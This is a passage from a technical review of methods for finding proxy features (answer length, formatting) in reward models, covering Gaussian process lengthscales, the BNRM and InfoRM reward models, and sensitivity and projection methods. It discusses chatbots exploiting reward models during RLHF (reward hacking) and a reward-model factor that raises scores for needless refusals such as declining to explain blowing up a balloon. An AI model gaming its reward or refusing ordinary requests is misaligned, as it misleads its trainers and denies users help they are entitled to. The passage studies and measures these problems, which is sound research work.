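The published lengthscales are averages over only those folds in which optimisation improved accuracy by more than 3%. Leaving out runs where optimisation did harm is reasonable, but the selection depends on test accuracy, which was noisy. Across repeated training runs with different random seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.03. If that applies to each fold, and the optimised and unoptimised models vary independently, the difference in their accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.042. Optimisation that had no real effect would then exceed the 3% threshold in about 24% of folds, or roughly eight of the 32.

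Averaging over folds also provides less confirmation than it seems to. Any two folds share 30 of their 31 training topics, so similar lengthscales in both are hardly independent evidence. An average can hide large differences between folds, since a mean of 3 over five folds could come from one lengthscale of 11 and four that never moved from 1.

### What the mistakes revealed

Simpson and Gurevych also read the arguments that their models misjudged, comparing a version trained only on the linguistic features with one trained only on word embeddings. The linguistic-features version underrated several arguments that made a logical point but contained spelling and grammar mistakes. The embeddings version overrated arguments full of exclamation marks and capital letters. Unlike the lengthscales, these observations show whether a cue raised or lowered the score, and they include concrete cases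 in which the cue led to the wrong answer.

A model built with a different method also used careful spelling as a cue. Toledo and colleagues found that their BERT model, trained on different arguments, tended to fail when a persuasive argument was badly written. In one of their examples, the annotators preferred an argument against fossil fuels that contained several typos, but the model chose the cleanly written argument it was paired with.

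Reading a model's mistakes also has a limitation, because it can reveal a proxy only where the proxy disagrees with the labels. Picking the longer argument gives the right answer on 76% of the pairs, so a model that relied heavily on length would leave few mistakes to read. That reliance would show up only on pairs chosen or edited so that the longer argument is no better.

In their 2019 paper, Simpson and Gurevych returned to fixed lengthscales and left optimising them to future work. They multiplied the median heuristic by $20\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of features, after comparing four multipliers by accuracy on the training data. Their new model, crowdGPPL, applies the idea of ARD to differences between people. It represents these differences as up to 50 hidden components of taste, each with its own learned scale, and many of the scales shrank towards zero. On a sample of the raw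 judgments, which came from 1,442 workers, it predicted the consensus correctly 79% of the time, compared with 77% for a single shared score. The scales show roughly how many kinds of disagreement the model needed, but the components are unlabelled, so they don't show which features of an argument the crowd disagreed about.

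## A sparse Bayesian reward model for language models

Simpson and Gurevych could learn a lengthscale for every feature because they started from a table of features. A reward model built from a language model has no such table, and nobody seems to have published a reward model of this kind with a true ARD prior. The closest method is the Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM), which Duan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. BNRM splits each answer's reward into many parts and uses priors that favour only a few being active. Duan and colleagues expect this to suppress proxy features such as length and formatting without anyone having to list them.

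### From hidden representation to reward

An ordinary reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of $h$, the language model's last hidden representation. BNRM first turns the representation into a list of non-negative numbers $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$, called factors, which differ from answer to answer. Each factor has a global weight $\Phi_k$, which is also non-negative and is the same for every answer. The reward is

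$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k(x, y)\, \Phi_k$$

A factor with a global weight near zero has almost no effect on any answer's reward. No factor can lower a reward, because no term in the sum can be negative. So BNRM can rank a rude answer below a polite one only by giving the polite one a higher value on at least one factor.

The factors and the global weights have Gamma priors, with a density proportional to $x^{a-1}e^{-bx}$. When $a$ is below 1, the density has a sharp peak at zero and a long tail. With $a = b = 0.5$, for example, the mean is 1, but about a quarter of the values are below 0.1. Tipping put a Gamma prior on the precisions, whereas BNRM puts one directly on the factors and weights.

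The exact posterior has no closed form, so BNRM approximates it with Weibull distributions. These look much like Gamma distributions but are easier to sample. To draw a value from a Weibull distribution with shape $c$ and scale $\lambda$, the software picks a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$\theta = \lambda\,\big(-\log(1-u)\big)^{1/c}$$

This formula is smooth in $c$ and $\lambda$, so training can adjust both, as Rodrigues and colleagues adjusted $\mu$ and $c$ in their utility functions. Two small networks, each with 1,024 hidden units, compute the shapes and scales of an answer's factors from the language model's representation. A single pass therefore produces the approximate posterior for a new answer, without a separate optimisation.

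For each comparison, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) + \eta\,\big(\mathrm{KL}_\theta + \mathrm{KL}_\Phi\big)$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The KL terms measure how far the approximate posteriors of the factors and global weights are from their priors. The coefficient $\eta$, which Duan and colleagues set to $10^{-5}$, scales these terms.

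That number is very small for the factors. Rodrigues and colleagues maximised a lower bound on the evidence in which the KL term has its full weight. The equivalent for BNRM would count $\mathrm{KL}_\theta$ fully for every pair and divide $\mathrm{KL}_\Phi$ by the number of pairs, because it belongs to the whole dataset. With 40,000 pairs, the coefficient of $\mathrm{KL}_\Phi$ would be $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$. If the Bradley-Terry loss is an average over pairs, as is usual, BNRM therefore regularises the global weights at about 40% of the standard strength and the factors at 0.001%.

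### How BNRM differs from ARD

ARD learns a separate precision for each input, whereas BNRM uses the same Gamma prior for all factors. The KL term shows what this changes. For a global weight with posterior mean $m$, the part of the term that depends on $m$ is

$$b\,m - a \log m$$

This is smallest at the prior mean, $m = a/b$, and grows without limit as $m$ approaches zero. If the data provide no information about a factor, its weight settles at the prior mean, which is close to zero only if the modeller set it there. In ARD, the prior on an unsupported input's weight narrows as the weight shrinks, until the weight and the prior's width both reach zero. BNRM's weights are never exactly zero, so an analyst has to choose a cutoff, as with Gaussian process lengthscales. Learning a separate $b$ for each factor would bring BNRM much closer to ARD.

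The size of a global weight also depends on the scale of its factor. Doubling every value of one factor and halving its global weight leaves all rewards unchanged, and the priors only weakly favour one scale over another. An influential factor with large values can therefore have a small $\Phi_k$. A fairer relevance score would multiply $\Phi_k$ by the typical difference in $\theta_k$ between two answers. Cai recommends standardising the inputs of an ARD model for the same reason.

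The most important difference for finding proxies is that ARD prunes inputs that someone has named, such as length, while BNRM prunes latent factors, which are functions of the whole answer that the network learned during training. Suppose a model has three factors with global weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, and lengthening an answer raises the factors by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. The reward rises by $0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2$. BNRM has pruned the factor that responds most to length, but the reward still depends on length through the other two. In a linear ARD model, a zero weight on length would mean that the reward didn't depend on length, unless another column also carried information about it.

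### Accuracy with 40,000 comparisons

In the main experiment, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small open language model from Google, on 40,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback preference dataset. They compared BNRM with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model built on the same language model.

| Test | Ordinary model | BNRM |
|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback, unseen pairs | 68.8% | 74.2% |
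| HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 83.6% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| RewardBench, average | 64.5% | 72.5% |
| RewardBench, chat | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 37.3% | 43.3% |
| RewardBench, safety | 59.9% | 80.9% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 64.8% | 70.1% |

About two thirds of the improvement on RewardBench comes from the safety questions. With 400,000 pairs, the average improved by 5 points instead of 8, as expected if the priors matter most when data are scarce. Duan and colleagues also retrained the final part of a much stronger reward model with 8 billion parameters, which raised its RewardBench score from 92.5% to 93.6%.

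It is hard to tell which part of BNRM produced these gains, because the main comparison adds extra layers, non-negative factors, sparse priors and random sampling during training all at once. The learning rate was also five times higher for BNRM than for the other models based on Gemma, and ten times higher in the experiment with 8 billion parameters. BNRM reached 71.75% accuracy on unseen Unified-Feedback pairs within a quarter of a pass through the data, a level that was hard to reach with the other methods in one and a half passes. The higher learning rate could explain some of this difference in speed.

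Duan and colleagues test different values of $\eta$, which is the closest they come to an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributed. Reducing $\eta$ to $10^{-6}$ makes the priors ten times weaker. They call this their worst setting overall, yet it scored 72.7% on RewardBench, slightly above the main model's 72.5%. On this benchmark at least, most of the improvement apparently doesn't depend on the strength of the priors. Training the same network without the KL terms, and then without the restriction to non-negative values, would show what each contributes.

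### The drop in correlation with length

Duan and colleagues' main evidence that BNRM relies less on length comes from RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers in different styles. In its Hard pairs, the incorrect answer is longer and better formatted. The correlation between reward and length on this subset was 0.488 for the ordinary model and 0.123 for BNRM. Another method they tested, the ordinary model with a margin in its loss, had a correlation of 0.454.

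But accuracy on the Hard pairs barely improved. The two answers have the same style in the Normal pairs, and the correct answer has the richer style in the Easy pairs.

| RM-Bench pairs | Ordinary model | BNRM |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (style favours the wrong answer) | 33.6% | 36.3% |
| Normal (same style) | 61.7% | 62.1% |
| Easy (style favours the right answer) | 76.4% | 82.9% |

A reward model unaffected by style would do equally well on all three sets. BNRM still scores the wrong answer higher on nearly two thirds of the Hard pairs, and its gap between Easy and Hard is 46.6 points, compared with 42.8 for the ordinary model. By this measure, BNRM relies on style at least as much as the ordinary model. The gap is a better test of reliance on style than the correlation, because it compares the same kind of content in different styles.

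The correlation could have fallen for reasons other than a weaker preference for long answers. It appears to be calculated across answers to different questions, while reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection depend mostly on how a reward model ranks answers to the same question. A model can give short answers to one kind of question higher scores than before and still prefer the longer of any two answers to the same question. Safety questions are a likely source of such a shift, since refusals are usually short and BNRM's accuracy on RM-Bench's safety questions rose from 75.1% to 86.5%. BNRM may also rely less on length but more on formatting, since the Hard pairs vary both.

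Even if BNRM did rely less on length, this would not show which features the ordinary model used. The two models are trained differently and compute different functions, so BNRM's factors do not describe how the ordinary model works.

### What the factors mean

Duan and colleagues asked GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to interpret factors with high global weights. The prompt explained the formula for the reward and listed answers that activated a factor strongly. GPT-5 then had to name the factor, describe it and judge whether it stood for good or bad behaviour. They print three of the results:

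- Factor 491 (global weight 0.0289) responds to step-by-step instructions with numbered steps, bullet points and subheadings. According to GPT-5, it captures instructional style more than correctness.
- Factor 238 (0.0293) responds to very short answers, including standard refusals.
- Factor 343 (0.0302) responds to answers that handle safety badly. The strongest example is a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon.

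If these descriptions are right, BNRM has found some plausible proxies. Every factor can only add to the reward, so factor 343 raises the reward for needless refusals. The annotators had rejected the balloon answer, so in that case the factor moves the reward in the wrong direction.

But the descriptions are imprecise. GPT-5's description of factor 343 includes both needless refusals and explicit instructions for crimes, although a developer would want to treat these as opposite mistakes. Elsewhere, Duan and colleagues describe the same factor simply as safety refusal, which would make it a mostly desirable feature. Testing the descriptions on other pairs, as Movva and colleagues did with theirs, would show whether "handles safety badly" or "refuses" better predicts factor 343.

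Judging by the printed numbers, it also seems that no single factor matters much. The balloon answer has an activation of 0.97 on factor 343, the highest of any answer. If this is on the same scale as in the formula, the factor adds $0.97 \times 0.0302 \approx 0.029$ to the reward. That would raise the answer's predicted chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50% to 50.7%. The reward would then be a sum of many small contributions, and the descriptions of the top 20 factors would explain only a small part of it.

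The main experiments do not edit a factor and measure the effect. The simplest such test would set $\Phi_{343}$ to zero in the finished model, rescore pairs of helpful answers and needless refusals, and count how many rankings change. This would show how much of the preference for refusals depends on that factor, but checking whether the factor's description is right requires editing the answers themselves.

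Duan and colleagues report that their factors are reproducible. When they repeated the training with different random seeds, model sizes and datasets, the numbering of the factors changed, but seven broad families of meaning kept appearing, including safety refusal and concise problem-solving. This is useful evidence that the factors aren't arbitrary. They also argue, from results on non-negative matrix factorisation, that the decomposition is mathematically unique apart from the order and scale of the factors. That seems doubtful, because each answer has only one reward to decompose. A reward of 3 can be split into 1 and 2 or into 3 and 0, and we can't tell from the preference data alone which is right.

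### Amplified signals and suppressed errors

To show how the global weights help, Duan and colleagues compared the factors before and after weighting on the pairs in RewardBench. In 1,936 pairs (64.9%), the factors alone favoured the right answer and the global weights increased its lead. In another 761 (25.5%), the global weights were near zero for factors that would have ranked the pair wrongly, which suppressed the error.

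Together these cases make up 90.4% of the test set. They can't all be correct final rankings by the Gemma 2B model, which scored only 72.5% on RewardBench. Either the counts come from a stronger model, or many of the suppressed errors were still errors after the weighting.

The unweighted factors are also an odd baseline for this comparison. The network learns the factors and the global weights together, and training doesn't require the factors to rank answers well without the weights. A factor with a global weight near zero can take any value because it hardly affects the loss. Suppressing that factor is necessary for a good ranking, but this doesn't mean it captured a bias that an ordinary reward model would have learned.

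### Selecting and training on the reward

A reward model that depends less on proxies should hold up better under optimisation. Duan and colleagues tested this with best-of-N selection on 1,000 questions, with N up to 405. A separate, larger reward model scored the selected answers in place of people. As N grew, the answers selected by the ordinary model scored lower than those selected by BNRM. However, the scoring model was also trained on Unified-Feedback, so it may share some of the biases the test was meant to expose.

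They then used the 8-billion-parameter BNRM to train two chatbots by reinforcement learning and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following.

| Benchmark | Change, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Change, OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −1.44 | +2.27 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | −2.55 | −11.83 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | +5.37 | +7.49 |
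| MMLU (academic knowledge) | −1.59 | +3.06 |
| RACE (reading) | +16.81 | −3.53 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | +3.20 | −5.49 |
| HumanEval (coding) | +0.61 | +3.65 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | +39.35 | +5.77 |

Duan and colleagues report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points, but the eight benchmark changes average only 7.5 for the first chatbot and 0.2 for the second. More than half of the first chatbot's gain comes from TriviaQA, where its score rose from 32.64 to 71.99. Reinforcement learning on preferences can hardly have taught it that many facts, so it probably learned to give answers in a form that the benchmark accepts. Each chatbot also got worse on three benchmarks. None of the eight benchmarks measures whether a chatbot has learned to exploit proxies, so even consistent gains would have been indirect evidence.

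### A bottleneck instead of sparse factors

BNRM was not the first attempt to make a reward model discard irrelevant information. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, squeeze each answer through a noisy code. The language model outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $s_j$ for each number in the code, the software draws the number from that normal distribution, and a small network computes the reward from the result. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus a coefficient $\beta$ times a KL term, which for each number in the code is

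$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu_j^2 + s_j^2 - 1 - \log s_j^2\big)$$

This penalty is zero when $\mu_j = 0$ and $s_j = 1$ for every answer, in which case the number is noise and carries no information about the answer. Any dependence on the answer makes the penalty positive. For example, a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.82. ARD acts on the weight of an input, whereas InfoRM acts on how precisely the code can record anything about the answer. InfoRM has one fixed prior for the whole code, so, like BNRM, it doesn't learn a separate precision for each part of the prior.

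InfoRM's bottleneck removes information that doesn't help to predict people's choices. But the spurious features that Miao and colleagues want to remove, such as length, are proxies that do help to predict those choices. The bottleneck can therefore be expected to remove noise and weak proxies but keep proxies that predict choices well. Sparse priors have the same limitation.

InfoRM seems to make optimisation safer. In a simulation where a large reward model replaced human raters, training on an ordinary reward model eventually lowered the chatbot's score from the large model, while training on InfoRM kept raising it. In a test with real preference data, GPT-4 compared a chatbot trained on InfoRM with one trained on an ordinary reward model. On requests for help, InfoRM's chatbot won 54.5% of the comparisons and lost 12.0%. When the ordinary method included the standard penalty for straying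 from the original model, InfoRM's wins fell to 49.0% and its losses rose to 19.5%.

InfoRM scored close to BNRM in Duan and colleagues' tests. In the main experiment, it scored 71.2% on RewardBench, against BNRM's 72.5%. With the newer Gemma 2 2B and 400,000 pairs, it scored 80.7%, against BNRM's 79.5%. Both methods use a noisy intermediate code, and perhaps this matters more than whether the code's entries are sparse or non-negative.

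InfoRM's code can also help detect when a chatbot has started to exploit the reward model. Miao and colleagues noticed that when this happened, many of the chatbot's answers lay far from the original chatbot's answers in the space of codes. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with four language models and 15 datasets and turns it into a statistical test. The test measures how far each answer lies from the original ones, allowing for how widely these vary in each direction, and flags the answer if a distance that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The share of flagged answers serves as a warning during training.

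A flag marks an answer as suspicious without identifying the feature responsible, so someone still has to read the flagged answers to find out whether they are padded, overcautious or repetitive. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 classified answers as exploiting the reward model or not, using a list of known symptoms such as excessive caution and meaningless repetition. It could have missed a kind of exploitation that wasn't on the list.

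### Other priors on language reward models

Other Bayesian and sparse reward models have different aims. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* proposes a model that becomes less certain as answers move away from its training data. This helps to avoid undeserved high scores but doesn't show which features produced a score. *VRM* (2026) assumes that people weigh several objectives, such as safety, and puts a Dirichlet prior on the weights, so they are positive and sum to one. The weights change with the prompt, so safety gets more weight when a request invites a harmful answer. A small weight in VRM means that an objective matters little for that prompt, whereas in ARD it would mean that the dataset as a whole gives little support for the objective.

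*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) comes closer to ARD in form. In one experiment, the researchers keep the language model Llama 3.2 1B fixed and learn a weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in its final representation. A penalty proportional to each weight's absolute size sets some weights to zero. All weights share one penalty strength, which the researchers choose by testing several values.

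Replacing that penalty with ARD would be easy. Tipping's method would have to invert a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix in each round, which takes a modern computer seconds at most. Using the result would be much harder. If none of the 2,048 numbers mattered and they were independent, the threshold of one standard error would still keep about 650 of them. ARD could also keep a different set of coordinates if the representation were rotated, even though rotating the weights to match would leave every reward unchanged. Since length can affect many coordinates at once, a list of the ones ARD keeps would not show whether the model rewards length.

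## Eight equally important inputs that receive unequal relevance scores

Relevance scores can mislead even when every input has a name and the lengthscale search has finished. *Projection Predictive Model Selection for Gaussian Processes* (Piironen and Vehtari, 2015) reports a simulation in which eight inputs matter equally by construction, but the inputs with nearly linear effects got by far the lowest scores.

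### Eight sine curves

In the simulation, the output is a sum of eight separate effects plus noise:

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{8} A_j \sin(\phi_j x_j) + e, \qquad x_j \sim U(-1, 1), \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 0.3^2)$$

The frequencies $\phi_j$ increase in even steps from $\pi/10$ to $\pi$. Piironen and Vehtari chose the amplitudes $A_j$ so that each effect has a variance of 1. Each input therefore accounts for an eighth of the variance in the output, excluding noise.

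At the lowest frequency, only the middle of the sine wave fits between −1 and 1, so the effect is almost a straight line from −1.72 to 1.72. At the highest frequency, a full wave fits, so the effect falls from 0 to −1.41, rises to 1.41 and returns to 0.

Piironen and Vehtari generated 200 datasets of 300 observations each. They fitted a Gaussian process with the ARD kernel to each dataset by maximising the evidence, then averaged the relevance scores $1/\ell_j$. Inputs with nearly linear effects scored far below those with curved effects. Paananen, Piironen and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis* (2017) and found scores close to zero for half of the inputs. Noise can't explain the low scores, because the eight effects together have about 89 times the variance of the noise.

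### Why straight effects score low

A lengthscale measures how quickly a function bends, not how far an input moves the output. A function drawn from a Gaussian process with this kernel has a root-mean-square slope of $\sigma_f/\ell$ and a root-mean-square curvature of $\sqrt{3}\,\sigma_f/\ell^2$. All eight inputs share one $\sigma_f$. The table compares the two extreme inputs, assuming for illustration that $\sigma_f = 20$.

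| | Most linear input | Most curved input |
|---|---|---|
| Variance contributed to the output | 1 | 1 |
| Typical slope | 1.72 | 3.14 |
| Typical curvature | 0.10 | 9.87 |
| Lengthscale needed | about 12 | about 1.9 |
| Relevance score | 0.09 | 0.53 |

For the linear input, the lengthscale in the table is the one that gives the right slope. A much shorter one would allow bends that aren't in the data, which would lower the evidence. For the curved input, the lengthscale has to be short enough to allow the bends. The two inputs contribute equally to the output, but one score is about six times the other.

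Theory also links smoothness to long lengthscales. In *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions*, Pramanick and Karvonen (2026) studied noiseless observations of functions of one input. They proved that if the function contains no frequencies above some limit, the fitted lengthscale grows without bound, at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log n}$ for $n$ observations. Multiplying the function by 1,000 doesn't change this result, even though the input then moves the output 1,000 times as far. The growth can be slow, since $\sqrt{\log n}$ rises by only 41% between 100 and 10,000 observations.

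### What this could hide in a reward model

A proxy with a linear effect on reward could therefore look nearly irrelevant. This is an inference from the simulation, and nobody seems to have tested it on a reward model with a known dependence on length. Suppose a Gaussian process reward model adds the same amount for every extra hundred words, while its score rises and then falls as an answer uses more technical terms. If both features contribute the same variance, length will tend to get the lower relevance score.

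Length would still be easier to exploit than technical terms, because a chatbot trained on this reward gains from every extra word within the range of the training data, while adding technical terms stops helping after the peak. The long lengthscale also makes the upward trend continue further beyond the data before the predictions return to the prior mean.

How far this applies to length depends on how reward changes with it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that, in a reward model without any length correction, the relation between reward and length flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. If most answers are longer than that, a low score for length is correct. If many are shorter, the bend at 100 tokens would shorten the lengthscale and make length easier to notice. The risk of missing a proxy is greatest when its effect stays steady over the whole range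 of the data.

### Weights in linear models and in networks

The linear ARD model does not have this fault. Its weights are slopes, and a standardised input's relevance score is roughly its squared weight, so an input with a large, steady effect gets a high score.

The linear model has the opposite but milder fault of scoring curved inputs too low. On the eight sine curves, it would give the most linear input a score of about 1.00 and the most curved one about 0.61, because a straight line captures only 61% of the variance of a full wave. It can also completely miss a preference for moderate length, because the rise and fall can cancel out and leave a weight near zero.

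First-layer weights in a neural network behave more like lengthscales. Lampinen and Vehtari (2001), in *Bayesian Approach for Neural Networks*, explain why with a network that has one hidden layer:

$$y = \sum_j v_j\, S\Big(\sum_k w_{kj} x_k\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial^d y}{\partial x_k^d} = \sum_j v_j\, w_{kj}^d\, S^{(d)}\Big(\sum_k w_{kj} x_k\Big)$$

$S$ is the S-shaped response of a hidden unit, and $S^{(d)}$ is its $d$th derivative. The slope ($d = 1$) is proportional to $v_j w_{kj}$, and the curvature ($d = 2$) is proportional to $v_j w_{kj}^2$. Near the middle of $S$, where it is almost straight, dividing a first-layer weight by ten and multiplying the output weight by ten leaves the slope about the same and cuts the curvature to about a tenth. A network can therefore represent a strong linear effect with tiny first-layer weights, which are the weights ARD uses to compute its scores.

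Lampinen and Vehtari tested this with an earlier set of eight equally important inputs and a network with 20 hidden units. The ARD scores followed the average curvature of each input's effect more closely than they followed the effect's average slope or the error caused by leaving the input out.

Jylänki, Nummenmaa and Vehtari (2013), in *Expectation Propagation for Neural Networks with Sparsity-promoting Priors*, simulated 200 observations with ten inputs: one irrelevant, four with linear effects of increasing size and five with increasingly nonlinear effects. In the fitted network, a single hidden unit with a very large output weight carried all the linear effects. The first-layer weights for these effects were so small that the paper magnifies them 40 times to make them visible in a chart. The ARD scores of the linear inputs still rose steadily with the size of their effects, so they ranked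 those inputs correctly and were misleading only when compared with the scores of the nonlinear inputs.

Some researchers use first-layer weights as importance scores anyway. *An Automatic Relevance Determination Prior Bayesian Neural Network for Controlled Variable Selection* (2020) defines the importance of an input as the sum of its squared first-layer weights. An input with a strong linear effect can get a low score by this measure.

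One way around the problem is to give the linear part of each effect its own term, as Tipping did in the example with $0.1x_2$. But in a network, these terms are direct connections from the inputs to the output, and Lampinen and Vehtari warn that their ARD scores aren't comparable with those of the hidden layer. Cai describes a 2026 method, VARD, that avoids a single ranking. It fits a separate curve for each feature and classifies the feature's effect as zero, linear or nonlinear.

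### When the data fix only a ratio

Some lengthscales are hard to estimate. In the exponential kernel $\sigma^2 e^{-d/\phi}$, $d$ is the distance between two points and $\phi$ is the lengthscale. For nearby points, the average squared difference in output is about $2(\sigma^2/\phi)\,d$, which depends only on the ratio $\sigma^2/\phi$. Cai explains that, by a theorem Zhang proved in 2004, adding observations within a fixed region determines this ratio ever more precisely but never determines $\sigma^2$ or $\phi$ separately. Even with unlimited data from that region, an analyst could not tell a variance of 1 with $\phi = 1$ from a variance of 4 with $\phi = 4$, although the relevance scores would be 1 and 0.25.

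This theorem does not apply to the kernel in the eight-input experiment, although Paananen and colleagues cite it as a reason to distrust ARD with that kernel. The theorem concerns the Matérn family, which includes the exponential kernel. For this family, the data determine only a combination of variance and lengthscale, as Bachoc (2020) explains in *Asymptotic analysis of maximum likelihood estimation of covariance parameters for Gaussian processes*. The kernel in the experiment produces much smoother functions, and enough data can determine all of its parameters, according to *Sharp Asymptotic Theory of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Processes* (2026).

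Estimating a lengthscale accurately may take a great deal of data. Pramanick and Karvonen cite a proof that, with noisy data and $d$ inputs, the error in the lengthscale shrinks in proportion to $(\log n / \log\log n)^{-(d+2)/2}$. With one input, going from 300 observations to a million would only halve the error. Long lengthscales are probably the hardest to estimate. For a nearly straight effect, doubling both $\sigma_f$ and $\ell$ leaves the typical slope unchanged, so the two settings fit the data almost equally well. But *The Role of the Range Parameter for Estimation and Prediction in Geostatistics* (2011) notes that data can determine a lengthscale well if it is short relative to the region sampled.

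Cai argues that the ranking of the inputs is often more stable than the individual lengthscales. This seems plausible, since a change in the variance that all inputs share would tend to move their lengthscales together. But rankings can also be unstable. Paananen and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 50 random subsets of a Boston house-price dataset. ARD ranked each of three inputs, out of 13, first in almost equal numbers of subsets, whereas both of their own methods ranked the same input first in most subsets. They attribute the instability to poorly determined lengthscales, though local peaks in the evidence could have contributed.

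### Weak inputs among many

Adding irrelevant inputs makes weak effects harder to detect. Cai simulated three relevant inputs of decreasing strength, then added more and more irrelevant ones, refitting the model to 150 observations each time. With 40 inputs in total, the two strongest still scored clearly higher than the rest, but the weakest had fallen almost to the level of the irrelevant inputs.

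Cai's explanation is partly geometric. The kernel compares points by distance, and with many inputs all distances become similar. If the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two random points is 68% of the mean with three inputs, but only 19% with 40. The kernel then provides less information about which input accounts for a difference in output.

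Chance also affects the ranking, as the linear model shows. If two inputs are irrelevant, the larger of their two estimates is typically about 1.1 standard errors from zero. If 37 are irrelevant, the largest is typically about 2.4 standard errors from zero. A real effect estimated at two standard errors would rank first in the first case but behind an irrelevant input in the second. Weak proxies should therefore be hard to distinguish from noise when a reward model is checked against 84 features, the number on the list that Verhoeven and colleagues used. Weak proxies with linear effects would be even harder to detect, because automatic relevance determination also tends to give linear effects lower scores than equally important nonlinear ones.

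### Measuring how the predictions respond

An analyst can vary an input and see how the predictions change, instead of reading the lengthscales. Paananen and colleagues propose two ways to do this with a fitted Gaussian process.

Their KL method starts at a training point and moves one input by a tiny amount $\Delta$, such as 0.0001 standard deviations, while the others stay fixed. It then compares the predictive distributions before and after, $p$ and $q$, using the KL divergence, and computes

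$$\frac{\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}}{\Delta}$$

The input's score is the average over all training points. If the noise is normal and the predictive uncertainty is constant, the score equals the average size of the slope divided by the standard deviation of the prediction.

The VAR method makes larger changes to the input. It fits a multivariate normal distribution to the inputs and uses it to find which values of one input are plausible at each training point, given the others. It then calculates the variance of the mean prediction over those values and averages it over the training points.

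In the eight-input experiment, both methods still favoured curved inputs, but much less than ARD did. When Paananen and colleagues drew the inputs from a normal distribution instead of a uniform one, the scores were almost equal. The average slopes of the true functions may explain why the KL method behaves this way. The most linear effect's average slope is 61% of the most curved effect's with uniform inputs, and 84% with normal inputs. Adding 42 irrelevant inputs did not change the overall pattern.

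The average squared slope, a similar score that Cai recommends, can be high because an effect varies rapidly rather than because it contributes much to the prediction, although Cai says otherwise. For uniform inputs, it is about 3.0 for the most linear effect and 9.9 for the most curved, a wider gap than with the KL method.

Sobol' indices avoid this bias by measuring the share of the output's variance that each input accounts for. In the eight-input experiment, every input's true index is one eighth, leaving out the noise. Researchers often compute these indices from a fitted Gaussian process, but the standard indices assume independent inputs. *Spectral Signatures of Spinning Dust from Grain Ensembles in Diverse Environments* (2026), an astrophysics study, uses Sobol' indices and describes $1/\ell_j$ as an importance measure used "for convenience". *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow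 Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) cites work by Gu in which rankings by lengthscale compared well with Sobol' indices, but found lengthscales less informative in its own tests.

Paananen and colleagues used each method to rank the inputs in four real regression datasets and one classification dataset, then refitted the model with only the top few. Models refitted with inputs chosen by KL or VAR predicted better than those with inputs chosen by ARD, especially with the first three or four inputs.

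These methods suit an audit of a reward model because they follow the definition of reliance directly. They can also score each training point separately, which could reveal a feature that matters only for certain answers. As with ARD scores, though, the results apply to a separate neural reward model only if the Gaussian process approximates it well.

### Projecting onto smaller models

Piironen and Vehtari's own remedy is to check how well a model with fewer inputs can reproduce the full model's predictions:

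1. Fit a Gaussian process with all the inputs.
2. Choose a subset of the inputs and set the smaller model's lengthscales and variance so that its posterior at the training points is as close as possible to the full model's. An extra noise term absorbs the variation that the missing inputs explained.
3. Measure the remaining difference between the two models' predictions, which is the projection error.
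4. Repeat for other subsets. A forward search starts with no inputs and at each step adds the one that reduces the error most.

In the eight-input experiment, Piironen and Vehtari left out one input at a time. The projection error was, on average, the same for all eight, so this method correctly rated the inputs as equally important, which ARD had not done.

They also tested a forward search on data about house prices, car prices and crime, using 50 random splits of each dataset. Projection came close to the full model's accuracy with fewer inputs than ARD's ranking needed, most clearly for cars and crime. But the search took about 40 minutes for the 13 housing inputs, four hours for the 38 car inputs and 15 hours for the 102 crime inputs. Ranking by lengthscale takes no extra time once the model is fitted.

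Projection measures what Lampinen and Vehtari call predictive importance, the accuracy lost when an input is missing. Reliance corresponds to their causal importance, the change in the model's output when the input changes. When inputs are correlated, an input can have high causal importance but low predictive importance, because another input can replace it when it is missing.

### Lengthscales as a first ranking

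These researchers object only to using separate lengthscales as measures of importance. Piironen and Vehtari say that separate lengthscales often improve the fit, and Lampinen and Vehtari prefer them to assuming that all inputs have equally nonlinear effects.

Cai goes further and defends lengthscales as a first ranking that takes little computation. Every major software package for Gaussian processes provides them, and Cai thinks the ranking is usually correct with up to about 20 inputs and a few thousand observations. Cai recommends a sensitivity score instead when some effects are linear and others are nonlinear.

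When looking for proxies, a first ranking is a safer guide to which features to examine first than to which to ignore. A short lengthscale on a standardised feature is a good reason to examine it more closely, but a long one may belong to a strong linear proxy. Checking the features with long lengthscales needn't take much computing time. The VAR method's computing time grows with the number of features times the square of the number of observations, whereas each step of an exact fit takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations. With 84 features and a few thousand observations, scoring every feature should take less time than fitting the model did.

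## Proxies that are correlated with what people want

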